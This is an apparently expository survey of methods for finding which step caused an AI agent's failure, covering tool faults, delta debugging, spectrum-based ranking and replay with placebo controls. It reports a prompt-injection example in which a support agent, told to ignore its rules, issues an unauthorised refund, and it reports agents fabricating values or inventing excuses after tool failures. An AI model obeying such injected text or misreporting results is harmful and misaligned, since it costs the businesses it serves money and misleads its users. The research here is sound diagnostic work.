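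The result of the swap also depends on what the agent is allowed to edit. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports that a model given a whole file can find the bug even if it is pointed to the wrong function, but a model that can only rewrite the function it receives cannot. In the same study, without any location hints, an agent using Qwen3-14B repaired 3 of 105 bugs and one using GPT-6.1-Sol repaired 80. Supplying the location may hardly help an agent as weak as the Qwen3-14B one, even if it often looks in the wrong place, because it might not be able to write the repair. The simple view of reading predicts the same for a pupil who is weak in both skills.

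### Separating sight from judgment on a screen

Some agents work from screenshots and operate a computer by clicking and typing. If such an agent clicks "Cancel order" when it should have clicked "Exchange", it may have misread the buttons, decided on the wrong action, or chosen "Exchange" but clicked in the wrong place.

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) classifies a miss as a grounding error only if the agent names the correct target in its written reasoning. If the agent names the wrong target there, the error is either a misunderstanding of the screen or what the study calls a cognitive failure, such as misunderstanding the task.

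An experimenter can check these labels with an intervention. To test whether the agent misread the screen, they can replace the screenshot with a correct text description. The description should list every button and message, because mentioning only "Exchange" would also make the decision for the agent.

To test for a grounding error, the experimenter can supply the correct coordinates for whatever the agent names as its click target. This is easiest when separate models plan the action and locate the target, as in *GTA1* (2025), because the experimenter can replace the second model's coordinates without changing the plan. If the agent chose "Cancel order" when it should not have, correct coordinates will not fix the failure, since the error lies in what the agent saw or decided.

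### When the tool is at fault

Software often reshapes a tool's output before passing it to the agent, and can lose information in the process. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) looks for such losses by comparing the service's original output, the version the agent received and the agent's response. If a record is in the original output but not in the version the agent received, the software dropped it. A trajectory usually contains only the version the agent received, so it can't show this kind of fault.

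The answer key can be wrong too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of a set of database questions and rescored 16 agents. One of them, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, and from joint seventh place to joint first. In another set, *GBV-SQL* (2025) found 183 faulty items among the questions its own system had supposedly failed. In some of these items, stray spaces in the database made the official query fail.

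Researchers study how agents respond to faulty tools by injecting errors into the tools' output. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading. In some runs a tool returned an error message, and in others it returned a plausible but wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool worked correctly, so the 58.8% overstates how often they noticed the wrong value.

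The wrong values hardly changed the final state of the simulated system. Runs with wrong values ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. But Kraishan altered only what the tool reported. An agent can tell the user something false without changing anything in the system, and a test that checks only the final state would miss this.

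Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, looked at the agents' answers instead. They altered the output of data-analysis tools but left the underlying tables intact. For example, a tool might report that Store A had the highest revenue when the table showed Store B. Each agent did the same tasks with correct and altered output, so the correct run is an oracle swap for the tool. Across three agent frameworks, success rates were 92% to 99% with correct output and 26 to 39 percentage points lower with altered output.

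Models varied widely. On 34 numerical tasks with the same framework, accuracy fell from 100% to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 100% to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When altered output reached the models, GPT-5.4-mini gave the resulting wrong answer without checking or expressing doubt 79% of the time, compared with 26% for Claude.

The tool caused these errors, but the agents could often have recovered by checking the table. Tao and Yin therefore record whether the agent checked and what its final answer was. The result of the check also matters, because if every check returned altered data too, the correct information never reached the model. If a check returned the right store and the agent still named the wrong one, the agent failed to use the correct information it had received.

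In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) found that when a tool returned nothing usable, 14.10% of responses were dishonest. The model either stated a value that the tool's output couldn't support or declined with an invented excuse. Requiring the model to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered reduced the rate to 0.87%.

Kraishan tried a similar remedy, telling two models to check whether each result was what they expected, but they noticed wrong values about as often as before (59.6%, compared with 60.6%). A model can recognize an unusable result by looking at it, but has to compare a plausible wrong value with something else to notice the error.

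### When a tool changes the world

Searching doesn't change the documents, but other tools cancel orders, send messages or rewrite files. This complicates the test because a mistaken action also affects later steps. Suppose the shop's agent cancels an order by mistake, and the customer then asks when it will arrive. An experimenter could edit the agent's history to show the order as still active, but when the agent looks up the order, the database will still show it as canceled.

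When an agent's error has already damaged its environment, correcting only the history shows how the agent responds to different text in that damaged environment. Measuring the error's full effect requires going back to before it happened, or repairing the history and the environment together. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) discusses this problem.

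*ChainSWE*, by Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), measures how the damage an agent leaves in its environment affects its later repairs. Seven models tried to repair 304 bugs, grouped in chains of three to five related bugs from the same repository. In one condition, the researchers reset the repository before each bug and applied the developers' repairs for the earlier ones. In another, the agent worked in the repository as its previous attempts had left it. Agents repaired 58.9% of the bugs in the reset repositories and 36.5% in the inherited ones.

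Later bugs might simply be harder, but the results by position rule this out. For GPT-5.5 on the three-bug chains, they were:

| Repository | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Inherited | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

In a third condition, the agent inherited both the repository and the conversation from its earlier repairs. The average barely changed, at 36.9%, although GPT-5.5 improved by 4.6 points. Having the earlier conversation was usually not enough for the agent to overcome the damage. Agents may also be reluctant to start again. In part of *SWE-Residual* (2026), agents could discard the unfinished work they inherited, but none discarded all of it.

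Jin and colleagues also examined 663 failures on second and third bugs in inherited repositories. In 318 of them (48%), the same model repaired the bug when the repository was reset. Some of those repairs may have succeeded by chance on the second try. The first bug in each chain could be used to estimate how many. Both conditions start from the same code there, so when a model repairs that bug in only one condition, the difference reflects ordinary variation between runs.

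The gap may also be larger than in everyday programming, because the way Jin and colleagues selected chains favors the reset condition. To exclude bugs that were too hard in themselves, they selected chains in which another model had repaired more than half the bugs after resets.

The agent is also not clearly at fault for all the inherited damage. Where the researchers could trace a failure to one shared file, the earlier repair had changed too little about nine times as often as too much. In one case, the developers had changed five files, while the agent changed only the two that the bug report mentioned. A later test then failed because it relied on the other changes. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could not have inferred some later requirements from the earlier reports. In those cases, the reset gave the agent information it had never had, as well as removing its mistakes.

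### Cases that annotators can't settle

Tool faults and agent errors often occur together. *AgentRx* (2026) describes a failure in which an agent couldn't connect to a database and its query also contained a syntax error. The label was "System Failure", although restoring the connection would not have repaired the query. In another case, an agent miscounted the T-shirts in a tool's result. *AgentRx* calls this a misinterpretation of the output, but the agent may have read every entry correctly and then added them up wrong.

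Kraishan tried to distinguish agents that acknowledged a problem from those that noticed something odd and explained it away. A person and a language model labeled the same runs, but their agreement was only 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.69 when the labels recorded only whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason such judgments are difficult. Annotators usually can't obtain a correct replacement for a suspect action or rerun the agent from that point. Yeh and colleagues therefore count a step as an error if the agent does something wrong there, such as failing to handle a tool error, and this contributes to the failure, even if correcting that step alone would not have saved the run.

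Errors are especially hard to label when the tool returns an uninformative result and the agent then makes a poor decision. Suppose the shop's delivery lookup returns an empty list because a server is down, and the agent tells the customer that her headphones haven't arrived. One annotator might blame the tool for not reporting the failure, while another might blame the agent for treating missing data as proof that the headphones weren't delivered.

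Supplying the delivery date would correct the answer whichever annotator was right, so it wouldn't settle their disagreement. Replacing the empty list with the message "server unavailable" is more informative. If the agent then says it can't find the date, it can handle a failure that the tool reports, and a clearer message would have prevented the error. If it still says the headphones haven't arrived, the agent's handling of failed lookups needs fixing too.

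## How does software debugging locate a fault, and does the method work on agents?

Ordinary programs also fail long after the mistake that caused it all. A wrong line may store a bad value, which correct lines then pass along until the program crashes or prints a wrong result. Programmers call the search for the wrong line fault localization, and researchers have automated parts of it in two ways. One is to change the program's input or stored values and run it again, much as an oracle swap changes what an agent receives. The other is to compare many passing and failing runs and look for lines that run mainly in the failing ones.

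### Shrinking an input that causes a failure

Suppose a web page with 896 lines crashes a browser when someone tries to print it. Most of the lines probably have nothing to do with the crash. Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describes a procedure called delta debugging that finds the ones that matter:

1. Split the input into two halves and test each one. If the program still fails on one half, discard the other and start again.
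2. If no piece causes the failure by itself, try removing one piece at a time from the whole. If the program still fails without a piece, discard that piece.
3. If neither test helps, split the input into twice as many pieces and repeat.
4. Stop when the pieces can't get any smaller and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

In one of Zeller's examples, the input has eight parts and the failure needs parts 1, 7 and 8. No half or quarter of the input contains all three. But the program still fails after the procedure removes parts 3 and 4, and again after it also removes 5 and 6. The procedure then tries single parts, discards part 2 and stops after 19 tests. In a case study of the Mozilla browser, it reduced the 896 lines to one, and a sequence of 95 user actions to three.

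The result isn't always the smallest failing input, because removing two parts at once might leave a smaller one that still fails. Checking every combination would take too long, since an input with only 20 parts has more than a million.

Delta debugging could also help find the misleading text in a prompt, even when the prompt repeats it. If an agent quotes an old price that appears in two of eight passages, delta debugging would discard the irrelevant passages and one copy of the price, leaving the other copy. Since agents vary from run to run, the experimenter would have to repeat each test several times.

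The procedure can go wrong if the agent can reach the same wrong answer in more than one way. For example, the shop's agent that counted 17 days instead of 27 gives the same wrong answer with or without the amendment, so delta debugging would discard the amendment. The shortened prompt would then produce the wrong answer even if the agent counted correctly, so it would no longer show the counting error.

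In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, Zeller (2002) avoids this problem for crashes by counting a run as the same failure only if it crashes at the same place, after the same chain of function calls. For the shop's agent, an experimenter could count only runs in which the agent again arrives at 17 days.

### Copying values from one run into another

In the same paper, Zeller applies delta debugging to the values a program holds in memory. The method needs one passing run and one failing run. It pauses both at the same place and lists the variables whose values differ. It then copies some of the failing run's values into the passing run and resumes it. If the passing run now fails, the copied values include a cause of the failure.

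*Locating Causes of Program Failures* (Cleve and Zeller, 2005) uses a faulty sorting program as an example. The program correctly prints 7 8 9 when given 9, 8 and 7, but prints 0 11 when given 11 and 14. Partway through, 12 values differ between the two runs. Copying six of them from the failing run into the passing run has no effect, so the search continues with the other six. It ends with a single value, the third number in the list, which is 7 in the passing run and 0 in the failing one. Copying only this 0 into the passing run makes it print 0 8 9.

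An oracle swap works in the opposite direction, by putting a correct value into a failing run. Cleve and Zeller try this too. When they replace the 0 with 7, the failing run prints 7 11, which is still wrong because the user typed 11 and 14.

The mistake is in an earlier line, which makes the program sort one more number than the user typed, so it includes whatever value is next in memory. In the passing run, this value was too large to appear in the output. The stray 0 caused the failure, but correcting it would not fix the program.

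To find the faulty line, Cleve and Zeller repeat the search at different points in the run. At the start, the number of arguments determines whether the program fails, but later the stray 0 does. They keep checking points in between until they find where the cause changes, which is at the faulty line. The search also finds two later changes of cause at correct lines, so a programmer still has to decide which line to repair.

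The method can handle much larger programs. Zeller used it on a compiler that crashed on one source file but not on another that differed only by the characters "+1.0". At one point the two runs differed in 871 places in memory, and 44 tests narrowed these to one.

Agents are harder to test this way because two runs may never reach the same point, and their histories are difficult to combine. When Zeller copied 436 values into the compiler at once, it stopped with an error message about its inconsistent state, so Zeller could set that test aside and try fewer values. A language model given a history that combines two incompatible runs may answer anyway, and the experimenter might not notice that the test was invalid. It is safer to replace one complete tool result and let the agent produce everything that follows.

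### Ranking lines by how often they run in failing tests

Another approach, spectrum-based fault localization, uses a program's existing tests and doesn't change the program's values. Each test runs the program on a fixed input and checks the result. Software records which lines run in each test, then gives each line a suspicion score. A line scores higher if it runs in many failing tests and few passing ones.

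There are many formulas for this score. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, describe one called Tarantula. Another common one is Ochiai. If *f* failing tests and *p* passing tests run a line, out of *F* failing and *P* passing tests in total, the formulas are

Tarantula = (*f* / *F*) / (*f* / *F* + *p* / *P*)

Ochiai = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

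Suppose a program has 4 failing tests and 6 passing ones. Part A runs in all 4 failing tests and 1 passing test, so its scores are

Tarantula = (4/4) / (4/4 + 1/6) ≈ 0.86

Ochiai = 4 / √(4 × 5) ≈ 0.89

The table compares it with two other parts:

| Part | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.86 | **0.89** |
| B | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
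| C | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | **1.00** | 0.71 |

Tarantula ranks C first because no passing test runs it. Ochiai ranks A first because it also penalizes C for not running in two of the four failing tests. C can't be the faulty part if a single part caused all four failures.

Both formulas allow for a faulty line that also runs in some passing tests. Jones and Harrold show why this is needed with a program that should print the middle of three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One line uses *y* where it should use *x*. The program fails on 2, 1, 3. The faulty line also runs on 3, 3, 5, but the program passes because *x* and *y* are equal. A method that ruled out every line run in a passing test would rule out the faulty one, whereas Tarantula gives it 0.83, the highest score in the program.

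### Do the rankings help with real bugs?

Researchers have often tested these methods on artificial faults, which they create by making a small change to a correct program, such as turning a plus into a minus. *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2016) checked whether the results also hold for programmers' real mistakes by comparing seven methods on 3,242 artificial faults and 323 real ones from the same programs.

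Earlier studies had made ten claims that one method was better than another. Seven held up on the artificial faults, but none did on the real faults, where four comparisons favored the other method and six showed no significant difference.

A debugging method that does well on artificial faults can do poorly on real ones. One method, MUSE, makes small trial changes to each line of code and looks for changes that make a failing test pass. It often pinpointed artificial faults, because these faults were small changes that another small change could undo. Almost no real fault could be undone this way, and MUSE came last on those. Tests of agents that rely on injected faults could mislead in a similar way.

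The choice between Tarantula and Ochiai made little difference on real faults. A programmer following the Ochiai ranking would check 4.1% of the program's statements on average before reaching a faulty one, compared with 4.3% for Tarantula. The two formulas did equally well on 236 of the 323 faults. One likely reason is that few tests fail for a typical real fault. If only one test fails, they always produce the same order, because each statement that test runs is ranked only by how many passing tests also run it.

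In a program with 10,000 statements, 4% still means checking about 400. Also, 30% of real repairs only add new code, so in those cases there is no faulty line to find. Pearson and colleagues then count a method as successful if it points to a place where the missing code could go.

A good ranking may not save much time. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso asked graduate students to debug two programs, one with a Tarantula ranking and the other with only ordinary tools. In the main experiment, with 24 students, those with the ranking took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds to repair a Tetris game, while those without it took 14 minutes 14 seconds. The difference was not statistically significant for Tetris or for the second, harder program.

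The ten students who solved both problems repaired Tetris significantly faster with the ranking. But Parnin and Orso defined this group by its performance in the same experiment, so the result is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance would be.

They also tested whether a better ranking would help. For five of ten new students, they moved the faulty line in the harder program from 83rd place to 16th, but these students were no faster than the others. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. One explanation for the result is that students jumped around the list looking for lines that fit their own theories, instead of reading from the top. Seeing the faulty line was also not enough for students in the main experiment to understand what was wrong with it. Of the ten who clicked on it, nine kept using the tool afterward, for another ten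 minutes on average.

The ranking may also have helped students avoid fixes that left the original mistake in place. Several students without it made such a fix, stopping the Tetris failure by changing how the game calculates rotation. None of the students who used the ranking did this.

### Applying spectrum analysis to agents

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts spectrum analysis to multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles take turns on a task. Its method, FAMAS, starts with one failed run, runs the same task 20 more times, and then looks for steps that occur mainly in the failed runs.

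In one example, a system had to find the volume of a fish bag in a student paper about feeding a dragon. It searched with a poor description at step 3, got the wrong results and made a similar mistake at step 21. Other failed runs contained a similar search, while successful runs usually searched differently. When GPT-4o was given the transcript, it identified step 11 as the mistake, where a "file not found" message appeared.

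Lines of code stay the same from run to run, but agents rarely repeat a step word for word. FAMAS therefore uses a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to describe which agent acted at each step, what it did and what resulted. The model then groups steps by the same agent if their descriptions mean the same thing. Two searches with slightly different wording but the same useless results would count as one repeated step.

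FAMAS scores each step in the original failed run with the formula

score = *K* × α × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

*K* is a suspicion score similar to Ochiai:

*K* = ½ × [*f* / (*f* + *u*) + *f* / (*f* + *p*)]

Here *f* and *p* are the numbers of failed and successful runs that contain the step, and *u* is the number of failed runs without it. If a step occurs *n* times in a run, that run counts as 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ instead of 1. This slightly lowers the scores of routine steps, such as planning, that occur repeatedly in many runs.

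The other three factors have no counterpart in Ochiai. α is larger if the step occurs more than once in the original failed run. β is the step's share of the agent's actions, and γ is the share of runs involving that agent in which the step occurs. Ge and colleagues added β and γ so that the most active agents would not automatically look the most suspicious.

They tested FAMAS on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which three experts had marked the responsible agent and step. Of these runs, 126 came from automatically generated systems and had about 10 steps at most. The other 58 came from a system built by hand and had up to 65 steps. The table shows how often each method picked the right step:

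| Method | Generated systems | Hand-built system | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o, reading step by step with the correct answer | 25.5% | 7.0% | 19.7% |
| Tarantula | 0.0% | 6.9% | 2.2% |
| Ochiai | 19.8% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| FAMAS | 23.8% | 41.4% | 29.3% |

Almost all of FAMAS's advantage comes from runs of the hand-built system. On the 126 shorter runs, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o, and its lead over random choice could be due to luck in a sample that size. Across all runs, it named the responsible agent correctly 57.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the best GPT-4o method.

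The comparison is also weak because GPT-4o is long out of date and was given only the failed run, while FAMAS had 20 more. Giving the language model those runs too would show how much of the gain comes from the extra runs and how much from the formula. Ge and colleagues also tried other values for the 0.9 in the formula. FAMAS found 54 correct steps at 0.9, but 47 at 0.65 and 46 at 1. Since 0.9 was among the best values on these runs, FAMAS might do worse on new ones.

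Diagnosing one failure took 105 minutes on average, ranging from 38 minutes for the generated systems to 248 for the hand-built one. Most of this time went into rerunning the task and having the language model describe the steps. With only 5 extra runs instead of 20, FAMAS still found an average of 46 correct steps, so a developer could save much of the time and lose relatively little accuracy.

### Why the choice of formula matters more for agents

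Tarantula and Ochiai performed almost equally well on real software faults, but on agents Ochiai correctly identified the faulty step ten times as often as Tarantula. Ge and colleagues attribute Tarantula's poor result to tasks on which every run failed. Tarantula gives every step the same score when there are no successful runs to compare, and the researchers counted a tie for first place as wrong.

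Ties can also arise when some runs succeed, because an agent may do many things only once, such as open an unrelated page. If such a step appears in one of four failed runs and in no successful run, Tarantula gives it the top score of 1.00. Ochiai gives it 0.50, because the step is missing from the other three failures.

FAMAS's own formula strongly favors repeated steps. For a step that occurs *n* times in the original run,

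α = 1 + log *n* / log (1/0.9)

This is 1 for a step that occurs once and about 7.6 for a step that occurs twice. Suppose 11 runs failed and 10 succeeded:

| Step | *K* | α | *K* × α |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad search, once in every failed run and in no successful run | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Harmless planning, twice in every run | 0.76 | 7.6 | 5.77 |
| A mistake made once, in the original run only | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

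The factors for β and γ can multiply a score by at most 4, so the published formula would rank the harmless planning step above the bad search, even though the search perfectly separates failed runs from successful ones.

Favoring repetition seems to have helped on the Who&When runs. When Ge and colleagues removed α and the adjustment for repeated steps in *K*, the number of faulty steps identified correctly fell from 54 to 43. Agents often retry an action that didn't work, as in the search for the fish bag, so a repeated step may well be the harmful one. But the formula is poorly suited to finding an error that an agent makes only once.

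### Which assumptions break down?

An error that doesn't recur would be hard to locate even with a better formula. In the table above, the mistake made only in the original run has a lower *K* than planning, which occurs in every run. Spectrum analysis works on a program because the same faulty line is present in every test. An agent may miscount the days once and then fail in the other runs for different reasons. More runs would not help locate the miscount, because they would mostly add examples of those other failures.

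Random variation between runs lets FAMAS compare successes and failures on the same question, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. But an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20 extra runs. When every run fails, Ochiai ranks steps by how many runs contain them, which puts routine steps first.

Harmless steps can also match the failures by chance. Suppose 4 of 10 runs failed, and each of 210 harmless steps occurs in four runs chosen at random. There are 210 ways to choose four runs from ten, so on average one of these steps will occur in exactly the four failed runs and get a perfect score from both Tarantula and Ochiai.

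Grouping the steps adds another source of error. If the language model groups too broadly, it may treat a good search and a bad one as the same step. If it groups too narrowly, almost every step will be unique, leaving little to compare.

Spectrum analysis also can't easily separate an error from its consequences. Suppose the shop's agent handles the same return request ten times and fails to open the amendment in four runs. In those four, it compares 27 days with the 30-day limit and tells the customer she can return the headphones. Both steps occur in every failed run and no successful one, so they get the highest possible suspicion scores, although each follows correctly from what the agent had read.

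Opening the amendment scores 0 because it occurs only in the successful runs. The formulas score only the steps the agent took, so they can't flag a step it skipped, which is the agent's equivalent of a bug caused by missing code. One remedy is to count "did not open the amendment" as a step, which would also get a perfect score, but someone would still have to think of listing it.

Jones and Harrold describe a simple method that could produce such a list by finding lines that run in every passing test but not in the failing one. For the shop's agent, the method would find the missing step if every successful run opened the amendment, but would miss it if even one run learned about the 21-day limit from another page instead.

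### Combining rankings with other methods

Language models can now improve on spectrum rankings for ordinary software. In *Enhancing LLM-based Fault Localization with a Functionality-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework*, Shi, Li and Chen (2025) had a model describe what a failing test was meant to check, then searched the program for code that does something similar. On 395 real faults, this method found the faulty function more often than the spectrum-based methods they compared it with.

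Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Fault Localization via Graph-Based Retrieval and Reflexion*, using a spectrum formula to rank functions before language models examined them. They found that the order of the list could change the accuracy of the model's first choice by up to 22%, even though the model eventually saw every function.

A ranking of an agent's steps could serve the same purpose. FAMAS identifies a step but doesn't show whether the agent failed to find information, misread it or reasoned badly from it. A developer could correct each of the few highest-ranked steps in turn and let the agent continue from each correction. In the shop example, this would separate the error from its consequences, because supplying the amendment would change the agent's later comparison, but correcting the comparison would not make the agent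 open the amendment.

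## How can replaying a run show which step caused the failure?

To test whether a step caused a failure, a developer can restore the run to just before that step, change one thing and let the same agent continue. Because the agent may act differently each time, the developer repeats this several times and compares the success rate with that of continuations in which nothing was changed.

Suppose the shop's agent never opened the amendment to the returns policy. The developer restores the run to the point just after the agent read the policy, makes it open the amendment, and lets it continue. If the agent gives the right answer in 9 of 10 continuations, compared with 1 of 10 without the change, then not opening the amendment was a cause of the failure.

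Restarting the whole task would be easier, but the agent might then make different early decisions and never reach the same situation. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures of multi-agent systems. The same failure recurred 68% of the time when they restarted the task, and 81% of the time when they rebuilt the recorded run up to the faulty step and continued from there. The difference was largest, at 26 percentage points, when they could reuse at least nine recorded events.

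### What can one change?

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five kinds of change. In the shop's case, they might be:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Resample the step | Let the agent decide again what to open, with no help |
| Replace the action | Make the agent open the amendment |
| Replace the result | Return the right delivery date instead of another customer's |
| Edit the history | Change "17 days have passed" to "27 days have passed" |
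| Switch the model | Let a different model take over from this step |

The second, third and fourth changes can work as oracle swaps at a single step, so they can also help show whether the agent failed at retrieval, comprehension or reasoning. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) does something similar with search agents, replacing the evidence or the query at one search and letting the agent continue from the next. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns the later steps where it can, but for some tasks it only predicts the outcome, which is weaker evidence because the agent might respond to the change unexpectedly.

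Resampling doesn't correct anything. It shows how much the outcome depended on a choice that the agent could have made differently. Shah's example is a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose it decides to refund in 40% of such cases and always carries out its decision. Resampling each step of the failed run would give these results:

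| Step resampled | Continuations that end in a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% |
| Decide whether to refund | 40% |
| Issue the refund | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% |

Resampling the order lookup helps as much as resampling the decision, even though the lookup was harmless, because the agent then has to make the decision again too. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which resampling still makes a statistically clear difference. In this example, that step is the decision, because resampling the next step is too late to prevent the refund.

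Which step the rule picks depends on how many continuations one runs. Suppose the agent changes its mind 5% of the time when it is about to issue the refund. Ten continuations would probably all end in a refund, so the rule would still pick the step where the agent decided to give it. A thousand would reveal the small effect, and the rule would instead pick the step where the agent issued the refund.

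Resampling also can't find a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the agent always takes the 21-day limit to apply to repairs, every resampled run will fail, and the developer has to supply a correction.

Shah tested the method only on small artificial models where the cause of failure was known. In a three-step model, it correctly identified the middle step as decisive. In another model, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and resampling one step at a time assigned them too much combined blame. Shah divides the blame in such cases using Shapley values, a method from game theory. These tests show that the calculations work when the assumptions hold, but they don't measure how often the method finds the right step in a real agent's run.

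### Why replay the original action too?

An agent that failed once may succeed when rerun with no changes. *MASIF* (2026) restored failed runs to a suspect step and compared correcting that step with changing nothing. For one system working on mathematics problems, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded without a correction, and correcting the step had no clear additional benefit. In four of the seven setups tested, corrections raised the success rate substantially above that of unchanged replays.

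Reruns can also turn success into failure. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

Even a right answer doesn't prove that the rerun avoided the original problem. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The agents couldn't get the weather records from the web pages they opened. In one rerun, the agents still gave the accepted answer of 30%, but acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns.

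The usual control is a placebo replay, in which the agent repeats its original action at the chosen step and then continues. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract the placebo's success rate from that of the correction:

*ρ*(*t*, *a*′) = (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ)

Here *t* is the step, *a*ₜ is the agent's original action and *a*′ is the replacement. *Y*ⱼ is 1 if continuation *j* succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *k* is the number of continuations run after each action, five in their tests. If the agent succeeds in 4 of 5 continuations after the replacement and 1 of 5 after the original action, the replacement raises the success rate by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or 60 percentage points.

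In one of their examples, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The automatic check found nothing wrong except that a required email was missing or incomplete. Different models suggested different repairs:

| Suggested repair | Successes after the repair | Successes after the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
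| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Raise a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last repair changed a refund that had apparently been correct. In the placebo, the agent issued the original refund and often completed the task from that point, which shows that the repair did harm. Without the placebo, the repair would look merely useless.

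Five continuations of each kind are too few to be sure whether a single repair made a difference. If the repair had no effect and 5 of the 10 continuations were going to succeed anyway, those successes would still split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 between the two kinds about 21% of the time. Scores averaged over many failures are more reliable.

### How well do models choose repairs?

Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the full records of 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, in the simulated back office of an online retailer. They told each model that the run had failed but not why, and asked it to choose one step and one replacement action. The software removed or shortened any free text in that action so that the model couldn't use it to tell the agent what to do next.

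The best model, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored +32.3. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because some runs contained several separate mistakes and one action could correct only one of them.

These scores don't establish a ranking. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Haiku scored +47.4, close to the top scores.

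Individual diagnoses were less stable than the averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, its overall score changed by only 3.5 points, but it chose a different step for 26% of the failures. Its score on a given failure changed by 21 points on average.

Subtracting the placebo reversed the ranking of the two models. After Claude Fable 5.1's repairs, 47.7% of continuations succeeded, compared with 45.5% after Claude Opus 5.5's. But Fable had tended to choose steps from which the agent was more likely to recover anyway. With the placebo subtracted, Fable scored +36.1 and Opus +42.9. Choosing a step at random and repeating the original action led to success 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo for comparison, that would have looked like a moderately good repair.

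The results apply mainly to errors that agents make repeatedly. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task and rarely recovered in a placebo replay. Of the 62 failures, 41 came from one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They also tried to collect failures from a stronger model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but it failed repeatedly on only three tasks in 210 attempts. In placebo replays of those three, it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. When an agent recovers that often without a repair, a repair can't improve the result much, and researchers need many more continuations to show that it helped.

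### The repair point and the original cause

A high score doesn't show that the failure began at the repaired step, because a late correction can make up for an earlier failure. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent fails to read a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy may fix the run, but so may correcting the refund at step 40.

The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction is enough to make the run succeed, so finding it means testing earlier steps as well. *AgenTracer*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), automates this search. The system gives a language model the failed run and the correct solution, and the model generates a small correction to the first step. The system then continues the run from the corrected step and checks the result. If the run still fails, the system repeats the process with the second step,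 and so on until a correction works.

Zhang and colleagues also inject faults into successful runs. They change one action and, if the run then fails, record that step as the cause. The two methods gave them more than 2,000 labeled failures. They used these to train a model with 8 billion parameters to find the faulty step by reading the record. On the Who&When failures, with the correct answer provided, it found the step in 20.7% of runs from the hand-built system and 42.9% of runs from the generated ones. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the larger models they tested, found it in 17.2% and 40.7%.

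The search can blame a step that is too early. The published procedure runs one continuation per correction and has no placebo. Suppose the real error is at step 10, and each rerun from an earlier step has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck. The chance that at least one of the first nine tests succeeds by luck is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, and the search would then stop at the wrong step. A correction could also reveal part of the answer, since the model that writes it has access to the solution. Zhang and colleagues instruct the model not to reveal the complete solution, but a strong hint at step 1 could still make up for a mistake at step 10.

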